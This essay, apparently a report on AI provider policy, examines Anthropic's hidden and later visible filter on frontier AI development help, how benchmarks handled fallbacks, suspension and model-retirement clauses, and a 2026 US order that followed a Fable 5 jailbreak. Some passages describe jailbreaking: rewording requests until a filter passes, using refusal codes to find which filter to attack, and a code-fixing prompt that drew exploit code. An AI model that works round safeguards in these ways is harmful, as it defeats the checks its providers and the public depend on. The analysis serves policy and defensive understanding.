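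Anthropic limited this kind of help and hid the limit for separate reasons. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic said it was concerned about helping other developers build models as risky as its own without equally strong safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also work against people who ignore the terms.

Anthropic gave a practical reason for the secrecy in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Attackers who see every block can keep rewording a request until one gets through, but if they only get a poor answer, they may not realise there is anything to get around.

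But honest customers can't tell when a hidden restriction has affected an answer either. Ready (2026), who owns a small travel website and trains his own search-ranking models, raised this objection in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If Claude gave him bad advice about his models, he could not know whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. He also argued that ordinary software firms now do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago, and that Anthropic had not drawn a clear line between the two.

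This is the strongest objection because it doesn't depend on how many requests the safeguard affected. In the invented example of 1,000,000 requests a day, 0.03% would be 300. Anyone doing similar work would still have had to wonder whether the safeguard had caused each disappointing answer, and would have had no way to report a mistake.

Others objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, thought the restriction would increase the imbalance of power by letting Anthropic use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about its effect on scientists who build AI tools to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage"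 strengthened the argument that companies use safety as cover for monopoly. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could legitimately refuse to help competitors but made a serious mistake by concealing the refusal.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. On June 11, Anthropic revised the system card to describe the new safeguard. The restriction on frontier AI development remained, and the company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version.

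The visible filter seems to have become accurate fairly quickly. By September, Anthropic counted frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest rates of false alarms. Hiding the safeguard would therefore have helped Anthropic for a few months at most, and it would have given customers a reason to distrust any poor answer on the subject.

### What happened when outsiders tested the model

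Organisations that compare AI models had trouble telling what they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how several of them dealt with Fable 5's filters before the model went offline in June.

Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, scored Fable 5 in two ways. One used Opus 4.8's answer whenever the filter blocked a question, and the other counted every block as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, which moved it from second place to 94th. Yet its score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A customer who looked only at the index would have concluded that the filters hardly mattered, even though medical researchers would have found the model nearly unusable.

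The rate of intervention also varied widely. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long, multi-step tasks, the figure was about 35%. Test tasks contain far more difficult science than everyday use does, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions. They do show that a particular customer's rate may be far from the average.

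Agents' Last Exam also showed how easily a tester could credit one model with another's work. The filter sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the fallback may not account for the whole difference. Without the logs, the evaluators would have had only the combined pass rate of 22.0% and would have attributed it entirely to Fable 5.

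Testing software has begun to track refusals. The documentation for Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how to name a fallback model for Fable 5 and how to read the policy area behind each refusal. The insurer needs the same information to work out whether the filter, the model or the claimants caused a jump in its fraud referrals.

### What a provider should measure and disclose

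Before tightening a filter, a provider should run the old and new versions on the same requests and publish the share of dangerous requests each catches and the share of harmless requests each blocks. Anthropic came close to this with a filter for questions about nuclear weapons, which it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In early tests, Anthropic found that the filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous questions and raised no false alarms.

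Those tests used only a few hundred artificial prompts. If 300 of them had been harmless, a filter that blocked none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%, which in the invented example would mean nearly 10,000 wrongly blocked requests a day. A provider therefore needs a large sample of ordinary use to estimate this rate, and should report the sample's size.

It should also report the share of requests blocked for each type of use, such as programming, medical questions and document processing, and the share of customers in each who have more than, say, 1% of their requests blocked. Anthropic already measures false alarms by policy area and uses the results to decide which blocked requests to charge for. Since September it has charged for refusals over biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, even when the customer receives no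 answer. Measurements good enough for billing are probably good enough to publish. An attacker would learn very little about how to get past the filter from the rates for harmless use.

Customers can program their software to respond differently to each refusal code. Anthropic has separate codes for cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, extraction of reasoning and other harms. A blocked biology request may succeed on another model, but Anthropic recommends no fallback for a request to extract reasoning, so the customer should change the prompt instead. Anthropic returns filter blocks and the model's own refusals with the same general marker, so the codes also help customers tell them apart. The insurer could count the codes each week and notice a tightened filter within days, even if it had missed the announcement.

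Attackers can use the same codes to learn which filter to work on. Anthropic says it charges for some blocked requests to disrupt large-scale probing of this kind. The charge makes probing more expensive, but honest customers also pay for some requests the filter blocks by mistake. Refunding confirmed false alarms would fix that without helping attackers much.

When a substitute model answers, the provider should say so in the answer as well as in a log. Anthropic's apps now show a notice and label the response with the model's name, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The API marks a fallback only when a model has just declined a request, not on later answers that come straight from the substitute, so the customer's software has to check the model's name every time. A notice about a filter change should give its date on each platform, because an insurer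 using Bedrock can't rely on the date for Anthropic's own API.

Customers also need a way to challenge mistaken blocks. In Anthropic's apps, they can use "Send feedback". The company says these reports help it narrow the filters, but it sets no deadline for a reply. Security professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users looser filters on certain less capable Claude models, and Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists. Neither programme would help an insurer whose ordinary claims are blocked by mistake.

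An adequate appeal would let that insurer submit a batch of blocked requests for human review and learn by a fixed date whether the filter was wrong and, if so, when Anthropic would correct it. The insurer should save the text and refusal code of every blocked claim, because it would have to supply the requests itself if Anthropic had kept no copy.

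## Suspending access in an emergency

A customer can usually keep sending other requests while disputing a mistaken block, but an emergency suspension stops all requests. The suspension clause in the customer's contract largely determines whether the provider had the right to suspend access and what it owes the customer afterwards. That clause is only a few sentences long in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms.

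### What a suspension clause contains

A suspension clause names the trigger, the event that allows the provider to cut access, such as a legal order or a customer's misuse. It also sets who decides whether that event has happened and how certain they must be. If the provider needs only a reasonable belief, it can be wrong and still have acted within the contract. A provider that may suspend access only when "necessary" bears more of the risk of being wrong.

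Other terms deal with the consequences of a suspension. Notice terms set when and how the provider tells the customer, and scope terms set how much it may cut off, from one user's account to the whole service. Restoration terms set when access has to return, and liability terms set who bears the losses in the meantime. If the insurer's claims software stopped at six on a Friday evening, these terms would determine whether the insurer had a right to a warning or to any help with the overtime bill.

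The most complete recent texts are OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI updated its agreement on December 1, 2025, effective January 1, 2026.

OpenAI's suspension clause probably changed little between the 2025 and 2026 versions. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary, lists three grounds for suspension in the 2026 version: a legal requirement, a breach, and the need to prevent harm. The 2025 agreement has the same three, but the summary doesn't quote the 2026 clause. The version approved on April 30, 2026 by the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, is better evidence because it keeps the 2025 definition of a "Security Emergency" word for word. A customer should still check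 that definition in its own copy, because the argument over dangerous models depends on it.

| | OpenAI, standard (2025) | OpenAI, US government (2026) | Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Law requires it; customer breaks the agreement or policies; a Security Emergency; late payment | Law requires it; a Security Emergency | Risk to or attack on the services; breach of certain terms; law prohibits supply to the customer; supply would cost materially more; a vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs; late payment |
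| Who decides, and on what belief | OpenAI, but law must require the suspension or an emergency must make it necessary | Same | Anthropic, if it "reasonably believes or determines" that most of these apply |
| Notice | Reasonable efforts to warn first; no warning where reasonably necessary | Same | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, with no duty to give it first |
| Scope | Reasonable efforts to keep a suspension for a Security Emergency narrow | Same | Any part of the services or all of them |
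| Restoration | Reasonable efforts to help restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the cause | Same, and the suspension may last only as long as reasonably necessary | Reasonable efforts to resume as soon as reasonably possible after the cause is cured, if it can be |
| Liability | No lost profits; total limited to 12 months' payments; none for government action beyond OpenAI's control | Similar, plus a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service | None for losses from a suspension; otherwise limited to 12 months' fees |

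Anthropic can suspend access for the widest range of reasons. One is a material increase in the cost of supplying the service, which does not depend on danger or the customer's conduct. Anthropic could conceivably use this reason for safety, for instance if a model became safe to offer only with expensive human monitoring, but it could also use it when computing prices rise.

The government version suggests what OpenAI will accept from a large buyer. Its main clause drops breach of the agreement as a ground for suspension. But an addendum still sends disputes about suspensions for breach through the government's own contract procedure, so an agency can't assume OpenAI has given up that ground altogether. OpenAI must, however, keep performing the contract while such a dispute is pending.

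A customer that uses a cloud platform also has to read the cloud company's own suspension terms.

### Whether the triggers cover a dangerous model

OpenAI's definition of "Security Emergency" covers only the use of its services by the customer or the customer's end users, and doesn't mention the model. The use must be one that could reasonably lead to a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement of somebody's rights, or liability.

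Suppose the insurer lets claimants chat with the model, and injured people start getting advice from it to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI could call this a Security Emergency even if nobody has misused the model, because the definition doesn't require misuse or fault. A claimant who asks a question is using the service, and that use could reasonably result in harm. On this reading, the definition didn't need to mention the model separately, since a hosted model mostly harms a customer's users when somebody uses it.

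The rest of the clause fits this reading badly. OpenAI promises to help restore access once it "verifies Customer has resolved the condition", but the insurer can't retrain OpenAI's model. If an end user causes a Security Emergency, OpenAI may first ask the customer to suspend that user's account. That makes sense for a fraudster but not for an injured claimant who received bad advice. Both provisions suggest that OpenAI had misuse in mind when it wrote the definition.

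OpenAI's earlier wording was broader. Its *Business terms* of November 2023 allowed it to suspend access to prevent a security risk or any other "credible risk of harm or liability" to itself, its services or a third party. The risk could come from any source, which clearly included a dangerous model. By May 2025, the terms required the risk to come from the customer's own use.

A customer could argue that OpenAI had knowingly given up the wider power. OpenAI could answer that the new agreement replaces all earlier ones, and that the new wording doesn't prove a change of purpose. If a standard contract is truly ambiguous, courts often interpret it in favour of the party that didn't write it, which would help the customer here. Anthropic's customers can't easily use that rule, because the company's terms treat neither party as the drafter.

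OpenAI has a weaker case for suspending a customer when the danger comes from someone else's use. If a stranger publishes a jailbreak that gets the model to explain how to grow a pathogen, OpenAI may want to suspend everyone's access. But the insurer uses the model only to sort claims, which creates no credible risk, so suspending its access wouldn't prevent a Security Emergency as OpenAI defines it. If the possibility that a thief could steal the insurer's access keys and try the jailbreak were enough to justify suspension, OpenAI could suspend any customer at any time, because any customer's keys could be stolen.

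The definition therefore probably covers a model that endangers people through the customer's own product. It probably doesn't justify cutting off harmless customers just because the model is dangerous when others use it.

Anthropic's trigger has almost the opposite gap. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", which include its API and related tools, whoever is responsible. A jailbreak could count as an attack on the services, because it defeats a filter that is part of the product. An AI agent that tampered with Anthropic's computers would also put the services at risk, even if no human had planned it. The trigger can't be limited to hackers, because "risk to" must cover something that "attack on" does not.

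A model that explains how to grow a pathogen may still be working normally. The people in danger are outside the service, and Anthropic's wording doesn't mention them, whereas OpenAI's definition expressly includes risks of harm. Anthropic could reply that a catastrophe would expose its services to lawsuits or a forced closure, but by that reasoning nearly any bad publicity would be a risk to the services, and Anthropic would have had little need to list its other triggers.

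The table below applies the three wordings to some possible emergencies. It shows the most likely readings, but a lawyer for either side could contest the doubtful ones.

| Emergency | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's staff use the model to commit fraud | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Hackers attack the provider's servers | Covered | Doubtful, unless they use the insurer's account | Covered |
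| Another customer finds a jailbreak for growing a pathogen | Covered | Doubtful | Arguable, as an attack on the filters |
| The model gives the insurer's claimants dangerous advice | Covered | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| The model tampers with the provider's computers during somebody else's task | Covered | Doubtful | Covered |
| The government bans supply to this insurer | Covered | Covered | Covered |

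A provider with a dangerous model would almost certainly shut it down before settling whether the suspension clause allowed it. It could also rely on other powers, such as OpenAI's right to update its services or Anthropic's right to end the contract on 30 days' notice. But 30 days is too long in an emergency, and a provider that relies on a right to update may have to give the customer different notice and a right to end the contract. The trigger for suspension therefore matters mostly because it affects what the customer can demand afterwards.

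Customers testing an early version can demand much less from the provider. OpenAI's 2025 agreement classes anything labelled preview, early access or evaluation as a beta service, which OpenAI may change at any time without notice or liability. Before release, most customers have no access to suspend. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI first opened the model to selected organisations on September 3, 2026, and planned to offer it to API developers in the following days. A pause in August could have delayed those developers' plans without interrupting their existing service.

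### How much protection the customer gets

OpenAI's promises are better than Anthropic's, although several are narrower than they first appear. If one of the insurer's employees misuses the model, OpenAI may ask the insurer to close that employee's account, and may close it itself if the insurer doesn't act promptly. The insurer's other staff could keep working. But OpenAI may also suspend the whole insurer for breaking OpenAI's policies, and the clause doesn't require it to try closing the one account first.

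In a Security Emergency, OpenAI must use reasonable efforts to tailor a suspension narrowly "to prevent or terminate the Security Emergency". This duty applies only to Security Emergencies, so the insurer can't rely on it to ask for something milder if the suspension is due to a legal order or a breach of policy. The duty also requires only an honest and sensible attempt. OpenAI could meet it and still cut off the whole account if it had no quick way to isolate the dangerous requests.

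OpenAI's duty to restore access has a similar weakness, because it begins when the customer has resolved the problem. This works well if the insurer has dismissed a dishonest employee, but hardly at all if OpenAI has to repair its own model. The insurer would then have to argue that OpenAI's right to suspend had ended and that its general duty to deliver the service applied again. The government version deals with this more directly by limiting the suspension to the time OpenAI reasonably needs to address its cause.

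Anthropic promises to resume service after the cause "is cured, where curable", without saying that the customer must cure it. This wording suits a fault in the model better than OpenAI's does. The insurer could at least ask Anthropic what remained to be done and whether it was making reasonable efforts to turn the model back on.

Anthropic's promise of notice is less clear. It says it will use reasonable efforts to give written notice and resume access "as soon as reasonably possible" after the cause is resolved. This timing most naturally applies only to resuming access, but the punctuation also allows it to apply to the notice. Notice could then wait until the problem is over, when it would be of little use. Under either reading, Anthropic has no duty to warn customers before it suspends access, whereas OpenAI must try to.

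Arguably, the notice need not be an email either, because Anthropic's terms allow it to send electronic communications through its dashboard or post them on its website. An insurer that monitors only its contracts inbox might not learn of a suspension until its systems return errors.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. On June 12, it received a US export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including those who worked at Anthropic. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, but US rules can also treat giving a foreign national access within the country as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order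 unprecedented and reported that, according to a US official, the Commerce Department had sent it.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card may show where a customer banks, but not their citizenship. If an insurer in Ohio employed a Canadian claims handler, Anthropic would see only requests from the insurer's software.

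The shutdown cut off US citizens whom the order didn't cover, but Anthropic left all its other models running. Customers who had prepared a fallback to Opus 4.8 could keep working.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might let a provider keep some customers connected under a similar order. They would also require businesses to collect citizenship information from staff whose work, such as sorting insurance claims, had never required it, and the records might be useless if the next order used a different criterion.

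### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

Anthropic said that day that the letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, but said it had received only verbal evidence of one. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

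Anthropic's account on June 30 was a little less reassuring. The government had acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' report, which described one case where Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested eight other models to see whether this was a new danger. All of them could produce the same demonstration, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

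Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a widely used commercial model. It argued that every developer's safeguards can be bypassed in some narrow way, so applying that standard to all of them would stop the release of nearly every new frontier model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

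The comparison with other models is good evidence that this technique added little to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence that the government had nothing to worry about. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Researchers had got past one of those safeguards almost immediately, so an official could reasonably have wondered what else they would soon find. That concern called for urgent testing, but it doesn't explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem.

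According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later examined both its old and its improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center is a testing body within the Commerce Department, which had sent the order. Its researchers' opinion would have been much more useful before the shutdown.

Anthropic demands a fair process for itself, but its own terms don't require it to give reasons when it suspends a customer, or to choose the mildest measure that would work. Suspending a customer under a contract is not an exercise of state power, and Anthropic may need to act within minutes. Still, a suspended business has much the same interest as Anthropic in knowing what it is supposed to have done.

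### How access returned

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on June 26, and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, nearly three weeks after disabling it. The government may have approved Mythos 5 first because a short list of known organisations was easier to approve than a service open to the public, although Anthropic didn't give this as the reason.

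When Fable 5 returned, subscribers to most of Anthropic's paid plans could use it for up to half of their weekly usage limit until July 7. After that, they had to pay with usage credits. A promise to resume access, like the one in Anthropic's commercial terms, does not by itself determine the price or the amount of use.

Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity filter and, when it announced the model's return, listed several commitments to the government. It would give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the testing. It would quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards for independent testing, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint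 research.

Anthropic did not describe these as conditions the government had imposed. Some continued nearly two years of joint work, and others were new proposals. They would have been politically hard to refuse while the models were offline, so the difference between an offer and a condition may not have been very clear to either side. For customers, the most valuable part was testing before release, because officials who find a problem at that stage don't have to interrupt anyone's business.

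Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under its proposal, assessors would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it requires and how easily others could find it. For the most severe cases, such as an ongoing attack on a power grid, Anthropic would start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It planned to have a team monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

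On this scale, the technique in the Amazon report would score low for what it gave an attacker, because weaker models could do the same work. It would probably score high for ease of use, because it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. Anthropic and the government may have disagreed partly because one was looking at how little the jailbreak achieved and the other at how easy it was. A shared scale would have shown more quickly where the two sides differed, though it wouldn't have settled how to weigh those facts. It would also help define phrases such as "credible risk of harm", which providers now have to interpret for themselves.

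### What customers could claim

Anthropic's right to suspend was clearest for customers who were foreign nationals, because the order prohibited Anthropic from supplying them. A company staffed entirely by US citizens had a better argument against suspension. Anthropic may suspend when it reasonably believes the law prohibits supply "to Customer", and the order didn't prohibit supply to that company.

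Anthropic could answer that it could not have known which companies those were. It received the order on a Friday evening, the order was already in force, and a mistake could have broken export law. That night, Anthropic could probably have reasonably believed that it could not lawfully keep serving any particular customer. That belief became a little harder to defend as the days passed, since a customer could have offered proof of its employees' citizenship. But Anthropic's terms don't require it to consider such proof, and many companies would have struggled to vouch for everyone who used products built on the model.

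If the suspension was valid, customers could not claim compensation for their losses, because Anthropic excludes liability for any damage, including lost data or profits, that results from a suspension on one of its listed grounds. Customers who paid by usage had no new charges for Fable 5 while it was unavailable.

If Anthropic suspended a particular customer for a reason outside those grounds, the special exclusion would not apply, but Anthropic's general limits still would. Suppose the insurer had paid Anthropic $120,000 over the previous year. During the shutdown, it spent an extra $20,000 on another company's model and lost $50,000 in profit because claims moved more slowly. The $70,000 total is below the limit of 12 months' fees, but Anthropic also excludes lost profits and the cost of substitute services, so the insurer would probably recover neither amount.

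A business that had signed up on June 9 because of Fable 5 would be even worse off. Its fees for the previous 12 months would cover only three days, and the limit might be zero if the business hadn't yet paid a bill.

A similar order would have a different effect under OpenAI's standard agreement. The agreement lets OpenAI suspend a customer if "required to do so by law", but doesn't mention what OpenAI reasonably believes. A company with only US staff could therefore argue more strongly that OpenAI had no right to cut it off. OpenAI also warrants that its services will substantially match their documentation, which might help a customer whose documented model was no longer available. The agreement excludes indirect losses and lost profits, but doesn't expressly exclude the cost of a substitute.

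OpenAI would have a strong defence, however. It accepts no liability for failures caused by events beyond its reasonable control, and lists government action as an example. The dispute would then be over whether US customers lost service because of the government's order or because OpenAI chose a wider shutdown than the order required. If OpenAI couldn't distinguish US customers from others, the defence would probably succeed.

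Customers with spending commitments could lose more under OpenAI's terms. Fees are generally non-refundable, minimum commitments generally can't be cancelled, and the exception for events beyond a party's control doesn't excuse payments. An insurer that had committed to spend $240,000 in a year would still owe the full amount if it lost its preferred model for three weeks. It could spend the money on OpenAI's other models, but they might not suit its work.

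OpenAI promises to refund prepaid amounts for unused services if it ends the agreement because of a copyright or patent claim that it can't otherwise resolve. The standard agreement has no similar promise for models that OpenAI withdraws as dangerous. US government buyers have broader protection and receive a proportionate refund of unused prepaid fees if OpenAI discontinues a service they have contracted for. An agency that had prepaid $240,000 and used three quarters of the service could expect $60,000 back. It is doubtful that this covers a temporary suspension, because a service that OpenAI intends to restore is not obviously discontinued.

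Few customers could have obtained a decision on a dispute before the June shutdown ended. Anthropic's customers must try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before they can begin arbitration, and OpenAI's must wait 60. Anthropic's terms let either side seek a court injunction sooner, but a judge would be unlikely to order a company to restore access while a national security directive was in force. Customers of either company can end the contract for a serious breach only if the provider fails to correct it within 30 days. Anthropic's customers also have the simpler option of leaving at any time, as long as they have somewhere else to send their requests.

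## Safety exceptions to change and retirement notice

Providers replace and retire models much more often than they suspend customers, and they usually give some warning, called change notice. A safety carve-out lets a provider shorten or skip that notice when safety, security or law requires it. The carve-out matters only if the provider owed notice, and standard contracts require less notice than customers might expect from the periods providers advertise.

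### What the contracts require before a change

Section 2.3 of OpenAI's 2025 services agreement lets the company update its services. If an update "materially reduces" their functionality, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave with 30 days' written notice. This right doesn't cover beta features. ConductAtlas found the same five-day limit in the version dated January 2026.

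The clause probably doesn't require advance notice. It doesn't say when OpenAI must send the email, although other parts of the agreement do set times. OpenAI must give at least 30 days' notice before most changes to the agreement that it considers material, and new prices apply 14 days after it posts them. An arbitrator would probably conclude that OpenAI knew how to promise advance notice and chose not to here. The insurer could reply that a right to leave is little use once the old model has gone. But the five days run from the notice, not from the update, so the insurer can still leave if the email arrives late.

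The insurer would have those five days to see the email, rerun its test on several thousand old claims and decide whether to stay. The five days may start before anyone reads the message. The deadline depends on "receipt", but the agreement treats notice emailed to the account address as given when OpenAI sends it. If that address belongs to an engineer who is away for two weeks, the insurer could lose the right before anyone else there knows about it.

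Many changes that worry customers wouldn't trigger the clause. For example, if a replacement model refers more of an insurer's claims to fraud investigators, the insurer would struggle to argue that the change reduced functionality, because the new model can still do everything the old one did.

Leaving can also be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment falls due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause". An update that the agreement allows does not clearly count as cause. If the insurer had committed to spend $240,000 and had paid $60,000, OpenAI could demand the remaining $180,000. The insurer could argue that section 2.3 is one of the exceptions that allow it to cancel a commitment, but that section covers only ending the agreement and does not mention the unpaid commitment.

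Anthropic's main commercial terms contain no comparable clause about updates, though a customer would also need to check the service-specific terms, which are part of the contract. Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice, but this right covers the entire service and doesn't guarantee that any particular model will stay available for 30 days.

### The notice periods that providers publish

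The cloud companies' contracts have the longest notice periods. In its terms for Azure, its cloud platform, Microsoft promises 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service or removing a material feature. AWS also promises 12 months' notice before discontinuing "a material functionality" of a generally available service that the customer is using. Both promises have exceptions, and neither clause mentions AI models.

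For individual models, customers have to rely mainly on documentation. Microsoft's guide to Foundry, the Azure service that offers AI models, sets much shorter notice periods than the Azure contract. AWS lists the notice period for each newer Bedrock model on the model's card.

| Provider and text | Usual notice | Exception | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, retirement policy | 6 months for generally available models; 3 for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | "Unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline" | Documentation |
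| Anthropic, retirement policy | 60 days | None stated | Documentation |
| Microsoft, Azure terms | 12 months for a service or material feature | "unless security, legal or system performance considerations require an expedited removal" | Contract |
| Microsoft, Foundry guide | 60 days; 30 for previews | "emergency retirement with shortened notice" for compliance or security issues | Documentation |
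| AWS, customer agreement | 12 months for material functionality | Discontinuation "necessary" to address specified problems | Contract |
| AWS, newer Bedrock models | 6 months for most; 45 days for others | OpenAI's own exceptions apply to GPT-6.1 Sol | Documentation |

Models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026 have a different protection. They stay there for at least 12 months, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

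Google gives two weeks' notice before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias. That notice does not cover the retirement of a version the customer has pinned. For Claude models on Google Cloud, Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the service Anthropic manages, while Google sets the dates for the service Google manages. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to look up their retirement dates instead of relying on an email.

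It is doubtful that the 12-month promises protect individual models. AWS could argue that Bedrock's material functionality is access to models in general, which removing one model leaves intact. Microsoft sets a retirement date for most models at launch, 18 months ahead, and could argue that this counts as notice. A customer who starts using a model ten months after launch would then have eight months' warning instead of the promised twelve.

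### Promises that the provider can edit

OpenAI's and Anthropic's retirement policies have both become less generous. In late 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for publicly released models, apart from the little-used Claude 1 family, and gave newer models a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of those newer models, but when Anthropic announced its retirement in August 2025, it gave customers 76 days' notice. Anthropic now promises at least 60 days, and has kept close to that minimum for every retirement announced since February 2026.

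OpenAI made smaller edits to its policy in 2026. In August, it still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance required an early retirement. By November, it had removed that promise, leaving the exception with no minimum notice, and had added image models to the three-month class. OpenAI gave customers of older image models about six months' notice in June, but on November 10 it gave customers of gpt-image-2 only three months, half of what a business would have expected from the August policy.

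OpenAI doesn't always follow the policy as written. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027. The policy promises six months' notice for generally available models, and it gives no reason why these would get three and cites no safety concern about them. On October 30, a user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". The policy doesn't cover ChatGPT subscribers, who had lost GPT-4o in February, when OpenAI (2026) kept it available in the API.

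Developers could try to enforce the six months through OpenAI's warranty that its services will substantially match their documentation, which the agreement defines to include public web pages. They would argue that withdrawing a model three months early breaches this warranty. OpenAI could answer that the warranty covers how a service works, not how long each model lasts, and that it may edit its documentation. The developers' argument is plausible but far from certain to succeed. If it did, and OpenAI failed to fix the breach within 30 days, developers could terminate for cause without immediately owing any unpaid commitment.

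This argument is weaker for Anthropic's customers. Under its terms, Anthropic counts its documentation as part of the services, but it provides the services "as is" and does not promise that they will match the documentation.

Contract terms are only slightly harder to change. Anthropic can revise its commercial terms 30 days after posting the new version, which is half the notice it promises before retiring a model. OpenAI must also give at least 30 days' notice of changes it considers material, but changes to the agreement generally don't affect an order form both sides have already signed. The order form also prevails over the rest of the contract, so a notice period in the order form is much safer than the same period on a web page.

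### How carve-outs differ

An exception to the notice requirement can depend on what caused the change, which layer of the service changes, how urgent the danger is, or when notice is given. Many clauses combine two or more of these.

An exception defined by cause lists the reasons that excuse a provider from the usual notice. Microsoft's Azure terms, for example, list security, law and system performance. Customers can check the provider's reason against the list, and saving computing power for a newer model would be hard to fit under any of the three. The provider bears the risk of any danger the list omits. Microsoft's list omits harm to users, which is probably the most obvious reason to remove an AI model. Adding "harm" or "safety" would fill the gap but give the provider much more room to interpret the exception in its own favour.

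Anthropic keeps a model's weights fixed but leaves its filters open to change, so the exception covers only the filters. This lets a provider stop a jailbreak within hours without replacing the model the insurer tested, though the changed filter may block some claims. But it gives the provider no quick way to correct a fault in the weights that a filter can't recognise. Microsoft's exception for Foundry is narrower. Microsoft keeps the weights of a generally available model fixed and may apply security patches to the surrounding software that "don't affect outputs". A tighter safety filter would not fit that description, because its purpose is to change what customers receive.

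Urgency can shorten the notice period without removing it. Under OpenAI's deleted promise of "as much notice as reasonably possible", if the company could safely have waited ten days, it owed its customers roughly ten days' notice. Even one day would let the insurer switch to its fallback and warn its claims staff. But the provider has to choose the period during an emergency, and customers may argue afterwards that it could have given them longer.

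The most generous exception for providers lets them give notice after they act. They can fix the fault first and explain it later, when the explanation is less likely to help attackers. Customers lose any chance to prepare, so the provider needs to offer them something in return with the later notice, such as a full account of the change or a right to leave without penalty. Section 2.3 of OpenAI's agreement already allows late notice for ordinary updates as well as emergencies, and customers may have to pay to use the right to leave that comes with it.

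### Replacing a dangerous model in two days

Suppose the insurer lets injured claimants chat with a model it has pinned to one snapshot. On Monday, day 0, the provider discovers that the model sometimes tells people on blood thinners to stop taking them before minor dental work. It has a corrected model and wants to replace the old one on Wednesday, day 2.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft Azure |
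|---|---|---|---|
| Notice due under the contract | An email if the replacement materially reduces functionality, with no deadline | None in the main terms | 12 months, if one model counts as a material feature |
| Notice promised in documentation | 6 months | 60 days | 60 days |
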